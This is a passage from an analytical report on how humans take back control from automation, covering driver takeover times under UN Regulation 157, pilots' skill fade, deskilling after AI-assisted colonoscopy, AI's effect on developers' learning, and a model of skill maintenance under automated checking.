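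Pilots, too, can sometimes do something safe while they work out what is wrong. The Air France crew could have kept the pitch and thrust close to their normal cruising values. This would probably have kept the aircraft flying until the airspeed readings returned, even if the crew still didn't know why they had disappeared. Doing this takes practice, because a startled pilot has to make small corrections when the alarms seem to require large ones.

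Such rules work only if the designer has chosen a safe response to the failures they cover. Keeping pitch and thrust steady is right during a brief loss of airspeed readings in level flight, but wrong once the aircraft has stalled. An operator may therefore be able to act before understanding the cause, but still has to recognise what kind of problem they face.

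## How long drivers need to take back control

Unlike the crew of Air France 447, a driver answering a transition demand still has working automation. Under UN Regulation No. 157, it normally keeps driving until the driver takes over or the car begins to stop, so the driver only has to get ready to drive.

### From the demand to the stop

The demand to take back control starts with a visual signal plus a sound or vibration. A stronger warning follows within four seconds and must include something the driver can feel, such as a jab of the brakes. In the United Nations text published in March 2023, the demand ends only when the driver switches the system off or the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre.

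If the driver takes hold of the wheel without steering, the system switches off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. The car can do this by detecting that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, is looking at the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task. Any one of these is enough, so a driver can pass the check without looking at a mirror. Drivers can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel.

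Once the system is off, the car must not automatically switch to another mode that continuously steers or controls speed. It may reduce its steering help gradually, and emergency braking stays on.

The car must wait at least ten seconds after a demand before it starts the manoeuvre that brings it to a stop, and a manufacturer can make it wait longer. The driver can still take over after that, while the car is slowing. The hazard lights come on during the manoeuvre, and a car approved to drive itself above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes if that would get it to a safer stopping place, such as the hard shoulder.

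Drivers lose the guaranteed minimum wait of ten seconds when the car is least able to drive itself safely, after a severe failure such as a loss of power, failed brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. Under the United Nations regulation, the car may then no longer meet the other requirements, but it must still aim to make a safe handover possible.

If a collision is imminent, the car itself must brake, or swerve if that is appropriate, and it may delay handing control to the driver until the danger has passed.

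### An average of 2.72 seconds

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of takeover time with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average times, one for each group and set of conditions, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds.

That figure is well below ten seconds, but it covers very different situations. The 520 averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, people took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign. In another, the car gave them a 60-second countdown, and they took nearly 20 seconds on average. Some of the studies also tested Level 2 cars, whose drivers should already have been watching the road.

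The standard deviation that Zhang and colleagues report, 1.45 seconds, describes how much the groups' average times differed from one another. An average doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers in its group were, so adding two standard deviations to the mean, which gives 5.6 seconds, doesn't produce a time that covers nearly every driver. The averages are also too short because they leave out drivers who never responded, since researchers can't time a response that didn't happen.

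Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. Drivers may hurry less in a simulator than on a motorway because a simulated crash can't hurt anyone. Simulators are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how long drivers take on real roads. The table gives the main within-study comparisons.

| Comparison | Difference in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
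| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Visual activity with hands free instead of no activity | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Sound instead of a purely visual request (five or fewer studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |
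| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no activity (five or fewer studies) | 1.19 seconds longer |

Reading from a fixed screen delayed drivers much less than holding a device did. Zhang and colleagues point to research in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request to take over. They recommend forbidding handheld activities wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest that a mounted display might be safer. Age had no consistent effect on how quickly drivers took over. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

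In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under several conditions, so many of the recorded times come from drivers who had just practised taking back control. First-attempt times are about a second longer, and they are the better guide for someone who gets their first transition demand three months after buying the car.

These effects add up. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model gives a mean takeover time of 2.15 seconds for an urgent takeover on an empty road by a driver looking at a fixed screen. It implies a mean of about 5.2 seconds if the driver is holding a device and must account for other traffic, and the takeover is not urgent. Many drivers in those conditions would take longer than the average.

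### Drivers use the time they have

Urgency has one of the largest effects on takeover time, which makes measured takeover times an unreliable basis for setting a time budget. In an earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) listed the budgets that experimenters most often gave drivers. The mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds available, and 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds when they had 4, 6 and 7. A regulator who looked at only one of these results might decide that drivers need little more than a second, or that they need three, depending on the budget used.

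Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care. The psychologist Heikki Summala similarly distinguished people's ability to brake quickly in ordinary driving from their motivation to do so. A short takeover time can be a sign that the driver was in trouble. Several experiments found that drivers who had little time or were mentally occupied responded fast but dangerously, with violent braking or steering.

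Reviewers who considered how well drivers took over, as well as how fast, arrived at longer time budgets. Radlmayr and Bengler (2015) compared eleven studies and judged anything under 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver. Walch and colleagues (2017) discussed 17 studies and thought 10 seconds seemed adequate, though they warned that the driver's state and the traffic both matter. Ten seconds is also the regulation's minimum, but a small set of varied experiments is weak evidence for a rule that applies to every driver. Zhang and colleagues, with far more data, decline to say what budget would be safe, because they had mean times and crashes depend on the extremes.

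### What drivers do in those seconds

The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) examined what drivers did during a takeover and how long they took. Researchers recruited 97 drivers to use simulators and analysed data from 87 of them, 63 at University College London and 24 at Loughborough University.

Each participant made eight motorway trips, and the car drove itself for two to four minutes before prompting them to take over. In one scenario, the car approached a roadworks sign at 68 mph and the driver had to slow down. In the other, it was moving at 37 mph in congestion that then cleared, and the driver had to speed up. On six of the trips, the participant also had another task to do. One task simulated eating popcorn, using cotton balls to keep grease off the steering wheel. Participants moved them from a bag into a cup worn under the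 chin.

The researchers told participants to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so" and gave them up to 30 seconds. They did not mention the ten-second rule. The last two columns show how often people stopped the activity completely and put it away.

| Activity | Mean takeover time, UCL | Mean takeover time, Loughborough | Fully stopped, UCL | Fully stopped, Loughborough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
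| Playing Tetris on a handheld phone | 4.58 s | 5.25 s | 12% | 83% |
| Watching a film on a phone in a cradle | 4.28 s | 4.57 s | 16% | 44% |
| Doing a wordsearch or sudoku | 4.43 s | 4.67 s | 80% | 83% |
| Reading a magazine | 4.33 s | 4.50 s | 90% | 96% |
| "Eating popcorn" | 4.02 s | 4.59 s | 81% | 79% |
| Drinking water | 3.11 s | 3.87 s | 88% | 88% |
| Nothing, in congestion | 3.08 s | 3.24 s | | |
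| Nothing, at roadworks | 3.12 s | 3.58 s | | |

Individual drivers took between 0.70 and 24.40 seconds to take back control. Most took less than ten seconds, but some at both sites took much longer. The slowest driver had been reading a magazine, and a car travelling at 68 mph covers about 740 metres in 24.40 seconds. Small tasks, such as putting the lid back on a pen, caused some of the delays.

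At UCL, most phone users started driving without fully stopping what they had been doing. Many left the film playing. Others put the phone down but couldn't silence the game's music, and some glanced back at it or tried again to switch it off while driving. The regulation requires the car's own displays to shut down, but that would not have stopped a phone.

The Department for Transport suggests in its summary that failing to stop the phone activity led to quicker takeovers. Its averages give this limited support, since people holding a phone were the slowest group at both sites. They were quick only by the standard of the ten-second rule. A typical UCL phone user took over in under five seconds with Tetris still running, which would have counted as a success under that rule.

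At Loughborough, 83 per cent of participants stopped the handheld game and put it away, compared with 12 per cent at UCL. Loughborough's simulator gave back control only after the participant said "Ready to drive" and a researcher pressed a button. At UCL, touching a pedal or turning the wheel by more than five degrees was enough. Having to say they are ready may prompt people to put the game away first, and building that step into a car would be cheap and useful. But the sites also had different simulators and participants, so another experiment would have to test this guess.

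Eye-tracking glasses recorded where people looked from the request to take back control until the end of 30 seconds of manual driving. On average, they looked at the road for 22 to 24 seconds, the speedometer for less than two seconds, the rear-view mirror for a quarter of a second and the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second. Loughborough participants looked longer at the activity they were supposed to have stopped than at the two mirrors combined. Five of the 87 participants never looked in either mirror on any trip.

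These figures are worrying for anyone about to change lanes, but the scenarios gave drivers little reason to check behind them. The car was in the slow lane, and the task was to adjust speed. By the eighth trip, participants could also have learned that no vehicles approached from behind.

### Limits of the simulator study

The study probably made takeovers look faster than they would be on the road. Participants knew a request would come within minutes, and by the end they had answered eight. The researchers also excluded people who needed glasses and anyone with a speeding fine. Swapping reading glasses for distance glasses adds a step to a takeover, and older drivers are more likely to have to do it.

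Other features of the study probably made takeovers look slower. The simulated request was a beep and a written instruction, without the vibration or jolt that the United Nations regulation requires within four seconds. Nothing was urgent, and nobody had told participants that a real car might begin to stop. Someone who took 15 seconds because they felt no hurry might have been able to take over in six. The Department for Transport calls both requests planned, but the regulation lists road construction as an unplanned event, which a car may detect much later.

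The study is weakest on how well people drove after taking back control. At the roadworks, drivers who had been doing nothing took an average of 18.9 seconds to reach the target speed at UCL and 2.6 seconds at Loughborough. Of these drivers, 57 per cent at UCL and 21 per cent at Loughborough drifted out of position in their lane. Some UCL participants said the steering felt too light or too stiff. Differences this large between two versions of the same road suggest that the equipment or the measurements were partly responsible.

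The researchers found no significant effect of any activity on lane-keeping, but the data were so noisy that this is poor evidence that the activities are harmless. They also had no record of how each person drove without automation, so they could not separate the effects of a bad takeover from ordinary bad driving.

### How many drivers would respond late

An invented but reasonable example shows how a good average can coexist with many late responses. Suppose that individual takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, the long-tailed shape that also fits nuclear crews' response times, with a median of 3 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The share of drivers who take longer than t seconds is

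P(T > t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t ÷ 3) ÷ 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean is then 3.4 seconds. The assumed spread has some basis in data. In 14 studies that gave both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12 per cent above the median, which in a log-normal distribution implies a log standard deviation of 0.48.

The table applies this to a car that stays at 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

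| Time since the demand | What the car is doing | Distance covered | Drivers yet to respond, per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Driving | 108 metres | 5,000 |
| 4 seconds | Driving, with a stronger warning | 144 metres | 2,800 |
| 7 seconds | Driving | 253 metres | 450 |
| 10 seconds | Starting to brake | 361 metres | 80 |
| 19 seconds | Standing still | 524 metres | 1 |

About 4.5 per cent of drivers take more than 7 seconds to take back control, and 0.8 per cent take more than 10. If a fleet of cars issued 100,000 demands a day, 800 would end with the car starting to brake to a stop on a motorway because the driver had not responded within 10 seconds. Almost all of those drivers would take over before the car came to rest, but it would already be braking with its hazard lights on, possibly with a lorry behind.

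The number of late responses depends heavily on how widely response times vary. If the median stays at 3 seconds but the log standard deviation is 0.7, late responses rise from 80 to about 430. The magazine readers at UCL had a mean of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 3.39, which corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 0.7. But their times may not follow a log-normal curve. The researchers saw two or three peaks in many of the results, possibly because some people took the wheel immediately and others put things away first.

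It also matters whether lateness is spread evenly among drivers. At UCL, the long times tended to come from the same people, whatever they had been doing. A late rate of 0.8 per cent could mean that every driver is late once in 125 demands, or that one driver in 25 is late a fifth of the time and the rest never are. In the second case, a better alarm for everyone would be poorly targeted. The car could instead record who responds late and either stop offering them the system or require them to practise.

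### Why a rule has to reach the slowest drivers

Crashes come from the drivers who take longest to regain control, and no experiment has timed the slowest of them, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. A rule based on the average time would not give slower drivers enough time. The United Nations regulation deals with these drivers partly by making the car stop and partly by checking beforehand that the driver is available.

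A car can be slow to respond to a sleeping driver. A driver who falls asleep just after passing the check may go undetected for 30 seconds. The car must then give a warning, but it can wait another 15 seconds before issuing a transition demand. It normally can't begin to stop until ten seconds after that. If the manufacturer used all of this time, the car could travel for 55 seconds with the driver asleep, covering about two kilometres at 130 km/h. This is tolerable while the automation is working. If a severe failure occurs during those 55 seconds, the driver can't help, and safety depends on what the damaged car can still do.

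Even an awake driver could respond too late to a severe failure. If the car could hold its course for only four seconds, 28 per cent of the drivers in the example would not have touched the controls in time. The ten-second rule gives no protection against such failures, so the car needs enough spare braking and steering to stop without the driver's help.

### A fast takeover can be worse than a slow one

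Takeover time is measured up to the driver's first use of the controls, and many experiments counted a steering movement of two degrees. Understanding the traffic takes longer. The Department for Transport describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2017) in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the vehicles. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds to do this well, and 20 or more to judge relative speeds. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 40 seconds to stabilise their control of the car.

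Drivers are therefore worse off if they take over early. In an ordinary case, the car will keep driving competently for at least ten seconds after the demand, so someone who takes over after two loses at least eight seconds in which they could have looked around while the car steered. Yet the demand encourages drivers to take over quickly, particularly because the warning gets stronger after four seconds. To check that the driver is attentive, the regulation requires only one sign that they are looking in a useful direction.

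The Department for Transport recommends telling drivers to put things away and understand the road situation before they take control. It also suggests that the car's display should give the reason for the demand, since participants glanced at the display as if looking for information. A message such as "Roadworks ahead, slow to 50" would save a driver some searching. These proposals are sensible, but careful preparation takes time, which affects whether the ten-second minimum is long enough.

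Suppose that 5 per cent of the drivers in the earlier example take over wrongly, perhaps by braking hard in front of a lorry, and that mistakes are equally likely however quickly drivers respond. Together with the late responses, about 5.8 per cent of takeovers then fail. Now suppose that a new routine of putting the phone down and checking the mirrors cuts mistakes to 1 per cent but adds three seconds to everyone's response time. Anyone who used to take more than 7 seconds now takes more than 10, so late responses rise from 80 in every 10,000 to 450. The overall failure rate falls only slightly, to 5.5 per cent.

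The new failures are milder, because a car that slows down under its own control is usually safer than one controlled by a confused driver. But the routine achieves its full benefit only if the car also waits longer. Raising the minimum wait from 10 seconds to 13 lowers the failure rate to 1.8 per cent. At 130 km/h, the car travels another 108 metres in those three extra seconds, so its sensors would have to detect roadworks that much further ahead if it had no advance information about them.

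## How automation weakens the skills needed to intervene

Extra time helps only an operator who has the skill to use it. Unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the automation, can be poor because the person has lost the skill through lack of use. A younger operator may never have learned it, because a machine was already doing the job when they trained. A fully skilled operator may also perform poorly because they don't know what is currently happening, like the captain who returned to the cockpit of Air France 447 while the plane was falling.

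A good briefing can supply current knowledge but not a missing skill. Researchers need different evidence to show that people lost a skill than to show that they never had it. To show loss, they have to test the same people before and after they use the automation, or compare people who differ only in how much they practise. If the skill may never have formed, they have to compare people who trained with the automation to people who trained without it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish both problems from that of a reviewer who defers to the machine. Such a reviewer may be able to do the task but not be trying, which is easy to mistake for lost skill.

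### How reliability removes practice

Operators used to get much of their practice from the machine's failures. The amount is easy to calculate:

failures met per year = hours worked per year ÷ average hours between failures

The table applies this to an operator who works 1,000 hours a year. The last column assumes that failures come at random.

| Average time between failures | Failures the operator meets | Chance of a year with none |
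|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 100 a year | Practically nil |
| 100 hours | 10 a year | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 hours | 1 a year | 37% |
| 10,000 hours | 1 in ten years | 90% |

At the most reliable of these plants, 37 per cent of operators would not encounter a failure in their first ten years, though they would count as highly experienced by years of service.

Failures also differ in kind. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds, and an operator works 1,000 hours a year. If a failure occurs every 10 hours, the operator handles each kind five times a year. If a failure occurs every 10,000 hours, each kind occurs once in 200 years, so the operator will almost certainly be handling it for the first time. A company with 500 such operators would still see about 50 failures a year, so somebody there knows how each kind unfolds, but that person is unlikely to be on duty when it happens.

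The calculation leaves out the practice people get when nothing has failed. A pilot who lands by hand on a clear day is keeping up a skill that an emergency may require. Automation can take this practice away too, from the day people start using it, however reliable it is. Whether one failure a year provides enough practice depends on how quickly the skill fades, which the calculation also leaves out.

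### Which skills fade fastest

Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how well people keep skills they don't use. Within a day of training, people had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person then scored lower than 92 per cent of people had at the end of training.

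People lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and skills that depend on accuracy faster than those that depend on speed. This makes duties to intervene harder to meet, because understanding a fault and choosing a response are cognitive tasks. Someone who can still work the controls smoothly may also overestimate their competence.

A loss of 1.4 standard deviations is a poor forecast of how much skill a pilot with twenty years' experience would lose, since many studies of retention test people who have just learned an unfamiliar task. Gan and Gan cite a review of safety-critical professions by Vlasblom and colleagues (2020), in which retention depended on the original training, later practice or refreshers, and the complexity of the task. A veteran has an advantage on the first two, but it comes from years of doing the work by hand, which a successor who joins after the automation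 arrives won't have.

### What happens to pilots' skills

Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) had airline pilots fly a simulator by hand and found that their handling was related to how much they had flown recently. The relationship appeared in how the pilots moved the controls, which can change before the aircraft strays noticeably from its path.

Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and abnormal scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation they could use, and questioned them about what they were thinking. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised these skills. They had more frequent and more serious trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots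 whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) ran the largest of the three studies. They randomly chose 126 airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets and had each fly a precision approach by hand, following the needles that show how far the aircraft is from the correct path to the runway. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

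Ebbatson's and Haslbeck's results agree that a pilot's recent flying matters more than total hours. Casner's finding that hand-flying survives a lack of practice does not necessarily contradict them, because Casner and colleagues graded whether pilots flew acceptably, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far they strayed from an exact line. A pilot can become less precise and still land safely. A precision approach also tests accuracy, a kind of physical skill that research on retention suggests would fade. With only 16 pilots, Casner and colleagues could have missed a modest decline in handling.

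None of the three teams followed the same pilots for years to see whether automation weakened their skills. Long-haul pilots get little practice at approaches partly because their flights are long, and they would make few landings in a month even without an autopilot to fly the cruise. The comparison between fleets is therefore good evidence that lack of practice harms precision, but weaker evidence about how much of the harm comes from automation. Gan and Gan likewise conclude that nobody has isolated the link between a change in practice and later unaided performance.

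An airline simulator session in which the instructor announces a failure and the pilot then flies an approach tests the pilot's handling, which is better preserved than the thinking. A pilot could pass it and still fail to notice a faulty instrument on a dark night.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Medicine has the most direct evidence of how AI affects these skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems now analyze the video and mark suspected growths on the screen as they appear.

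In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, as part of a randomised trial, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction (795 patients) and the three months after (648 patients). They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, while staff got used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

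The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true effect could be small. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that any additional growths missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

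The comparison was randomised only within the second period, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have lowered detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

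The detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3 per cent, lower than before the centres had any AI. Randomised trials had led people to expect an increase of about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI may have made unaided examinations worse, both in those trials and in Poland, making the AI look more helpful than it was. A change in the patients would fit the figures equally well, since it would also have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

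The fall was also uneven. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would be expected if those early rates were partly luck. Among the 19 endoscopists, the five women's rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for roughly two-thirds of that shortfall. Because so much of the effect comes from five people, the study needs repeating with other endoscopists.

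### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if AI caused the whole decline, skill decay does not explain it well. The endoscopists still did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, down by less than a fifth from the first. It would be strange for an ability built up over 27 years to fade in three months of nearly normal use.

A change in how the endoscopists searched is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who get used to an aid may become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite one experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected computer support. An endoscopist who has learned to wait for the AI to draw a box on the screen may search less actively even when the AI is off. The effect on the patient is the same either way, but the remedy might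 be a reminder or a change of routine instead of retraining.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, such as to exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Reallocating skills in this way is a sensible goal for a hospital, but it lacks support as an explanation of the Polish results because the study did not measure whether the endoscopists had improved at anything else.

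In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov objected that the detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and harder to see. They also worried that trainees who rely on AI may never learn to search properly. The Polish team agreed that the loss could be larger for serrated lesions. They called their own study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

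### Later studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

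| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Afterwards they kept almost none of the gain, once the analysis allowed for who had done the examinations. The remaining gain looked larger before this adjustment because two endoscopists with high detection rates did about half the examinations in the last stage, while three others did 25 or fewer each. The experienced endoscopists neither benefited from the AI nor got worse after it.

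The confidence interval for the experienced group runs from a lasting fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A lasting loss is therefore possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams counted different kinds of growth.

The studies also tested different conditions. The Polish endoscopists were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after people stop using the system. Their experienced endoscopists did an average of 174 colonoscopies each in the last stage, so worse performance in the first ten or twenty would barely have changed the overall result. Those first few cases matter most for a duty to intervene, because an operator whose automation fails without notice has to perform well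 immediately.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed 4,712 matched patients from 2021 to 2023 at a single Japanese centre, where half the examination rooms had AI. Over the three years, the centre's 53 endoscopists did not get worse at finding adenomas when they worked without AI. Those with high detection rates at the start improved, and the others showed no significant change.

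*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, called it reassuring but noted that developers of the AI system were among the researchers. The cancer counts also suggest that the matching was imperfect. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the patients they examined without AI and 16 in those they examined with it. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers said that these cancers were too large for AI to have made much difference and attributed the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. That is probably right, but the same kind of difference could hide a modest loss of skill. Doctors could also have improved with experience over the three years, which could offset a loss.

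On balance, the colonoscopy studies justify concern about how doctors perform without AI in a department that normally uses it, but they don't establish that AI permanently damages experienced endoscopists' skills. Budzyń and colleagues don't claim that the fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent is a measured rate of skill loss.

### People who never learn the skill

Nearly all of these endoscopists and pilots learned their work before the automation could do it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that people who use AI for unfamiliar tasks may never develop the knowledge they need to supervise it. Bainbridge reported the same concern about the next generation of plant operators, and there is now some experimental evidence on it.

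In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) they had not used before. Half the developers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI help.

The AI group scored 50 per cent on average, and the group without AI scored 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code does not work. Debugging is the skill a person most needs to check AI-written code, so the group that used the AI was left less able to supervise it.

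Quiz scores differed greatly depending on how developers used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task, started with questions but ended up letting the AI write everything, or had it fix each error without working out the cause averaged less than 40 per cent. Others asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, asked for explanations along with the code, or had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood. They averaged 65 per cent or more, about as well as people with no AI. Those who asked only about concepts ran into many errors but were still fairly quick, because they solved them on their own.

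The experiment can't show that teaching people to ask better questions would remove the harm, because the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been keener or more able to begin with, and each pattern of use included only two to seven people. Only access to AI was randomly assigned, so the experiment supports only the overall difference between having it and not having it. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it is unknown whether the gap would have closed after a month of using the library at work.

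Other researchers have found better unaided performance among endoscopists who trained with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six newly trained endoscopists in Poland, three of whom had learned with AI. In each person's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, compared with 30.3 per cent for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5 against 7.1 per cent) and appear to have spent about a minute longer on each inspection, though many of the times were missing.

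The difference is less certain than the sample of 6,000 patients suggests, because it comes from comparing only three people with three others. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 per cent, so two groups of three could easily differ by five points even if AI had no effect. The Norwegian trainees, who had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used AI, kept no clear benefit after they lost access to it.

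The opposite results in programming and colonoscopy may both be right. A detection system draws a box around a growth that the trainee is already looking at, which gives immediate feedback on what to look for. The trainee still has to steer the camera, judge the growth and remove it. A coding assistant can do the whole job while the learner thinks about something else. If this explains the difference, people will learn less of a task when an AI tool does more of the thinking for them.

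Learners also seem to rely on these tools more than veterans do. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used AI detection. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert, while most of those late in their careers found the alerts distracting and stopped using the system. The sample is tiny, but if the pattern is general, tests of veterans will tend to understate the risk, because doctors who ignore the AI are unlikely to become dependent on it.

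No study here follows people from their first training with AI through years of work until the AI fails. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is hard to get. Usage records cover huge numbers of people but show only what they produce with AI, not what they could do without it. Controlled experiments can measure what people have learned, but only on a small scale. An employer could fill part of the gap by having new staff do a sample of their work without AI every few months and recording their scores.

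## What it takes to keep rarely used skills

An employer that wants staff to cope without the machine has to pay for their practice long before it sees any benefit. Gan and Gan model this by treating skill as a stock that drains away and needs refilling:

skill next period = share that survives × skill now + skill added by practice and training

One application of the model is to people who check work for errors with the help of an automated checker, such as engineers who review software changes that a program has already scanned. The model adds together the evidence from the people and the checker about whether a change is faulty. The organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for. Practice is expensive because people working by hand are slower than the machine.

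### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

The model's central result is that an organisation with a better checker keeps less human skill. This result depends on an extra unit of human skill preventing fewer errors when the working checker is better. Gan and Gan measure skill by how much it adds to the square of d′, the sensitivity measure from vigilance research. By their formula, one more unit would help the least skilled staff in their illustration catch about 10 more errors in every hundred with the weakest checker running. With the best checker running, those staff would catch only 0.2 more, because it leaves so few to find. With either checker out of action, they would catch about 16 more.

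Skill is therefore worth most when the checker fails, but the organisation has to pay to maintain it all the time. A better checker reduces what skill contributes on ordinary days, so the organisation spends less on maintaining it. The table shows the share of errors detected in the illustration, where the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | While it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
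|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

People untrained in the task would catch 12.6 per cent, so staff who work with the best checker have lost most of their advantage over novices. Their employer has stopped routine practice and pays for only a little training.

These results come from a simulation, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. The managers in the model know that skills fade and bear all the harm from missed errors, so complacency doesn't explain the result. They accept staff with weak skills because the better checker still saves money. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of all errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weakest, but when the checker fails it misses 41.3 per cent, compared with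 23.0 per cent. Managers who bear only part of the harm keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 per cent of the harm detects 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent for one that bears all of it.

These numbers assume that human skill adds evidence while the checker works. If people mattered only during failures, improving the checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable, and some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable. That condition holds for any checker if people are allowed to wrongly flag more than about 2.3 per cent of good work (the illustration allows 5 per cent), but it can fail under a stricter limit if the checker is weak. The illustration also assumes that staff lose 15 per cent of their skill each period and that failures last about eight periods on average, which gives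 the organisation time to rebuild. The drop would be smaller if skill faded more slowly or practice were cheaper, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed and that errors are no more common then. Both assumptions are optimistic, since a software update could disable the checker and introduce new faults at the same time.

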